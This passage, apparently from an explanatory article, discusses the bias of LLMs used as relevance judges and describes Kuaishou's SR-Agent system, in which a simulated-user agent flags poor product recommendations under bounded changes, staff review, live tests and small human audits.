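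The final score should come from people or, failing that, from a different judge. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) argues that if the judge has no more knowledge than the systems it scores, the test only measures how closely they agree with the judge. Oosterhuis and colleagues ranked documents by Flan-UL2's relevance labels and compared the result with a perfect ranking based on human labels. On one collection, the model's ranking scored 12.8 under the human labels and the perfect ranking scored 19.0. Under the model's own labels, they scored 23.7 and 17.4, so the model's ranking appeared better than the perfect one.

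A different model is cheaper than people as a judge but may make the same errors as the first. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* acknowledges that a model can be a useful judge if it has information that the competing systems lack, such as human labels for the same topics. For a personalised simulator, the equivalent would be recent choices by the traveller that neither the simulator nor the assistant has seen.

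### Human audits at Kuaishou

The Chinese video and shopping platform Kuaishou combines several of these safeguards in a live service. *SR-Agent* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adjusts the rules applied to recommended products after the main model has ranked them. An agent called UserSim reads a person's recent behaviour and flags recommendations that look bad from that person's point of view. For example, it flagged a list containing three nearly identical handheld massagers, which the existing rules had missed because the products were in different categories.

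Another agent works out why the rules failed, and the system proposes a change. It can choose only from four types of adjustment with fixed limits, and it cannot alter the ranking model. Each change must pass a retest on the flagged cases, a replay of past traffic, a review by the staff responsible for the rules, and a live test. If the live test goes wrong, the system reverses the change. Reviewers also audit a random 1% of UserSim's bad cases and 1% of the diagnoses.

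In a sample of 500 recommendation cases, staff working unaided found 36 bad ones. UserSim flagged 142, and reviewers agreed with 95% of those, which is nearly four times as many as staff had found. A version that did not account for what the user currently wanted flagged 114, and reviewers agreed with 91%, so the personal information seems to have helped. UserSim may detect repetition that people overlook, or reviewers may accept plausible complaints too readily. The reviewers were not the shoppers, so their agreement does not show which explanation is right.

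The continuing audit is also small. If UserSim flags 10,000 cases, reviewers check 100, enough to estimate an accuracy of 95% to within about 4 percentage points. A sample of that size can catch a sudden failure but could miss a gradual decline. Yang and colleagues do not report the audit's results.

The live test gives better evidence, because it measured real shoppers' behaviour. Over one month, with 2.5% of traffic in the treatment group, orders rose by 0.71%, clicks by 0.55% and browsing depth by 0.34% compared with the manually maintained rules. The test covered the whole system, so it does not show how much the audits, the limits on changes and the staff reviews each contributed.

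With these safeguards, each of Yang and colleagues' rounds took three to five days, compared with two to three weeks for the manual process. A round used about 36 million tokens and three days of reviewers' time, and the process still needed people at every stage.
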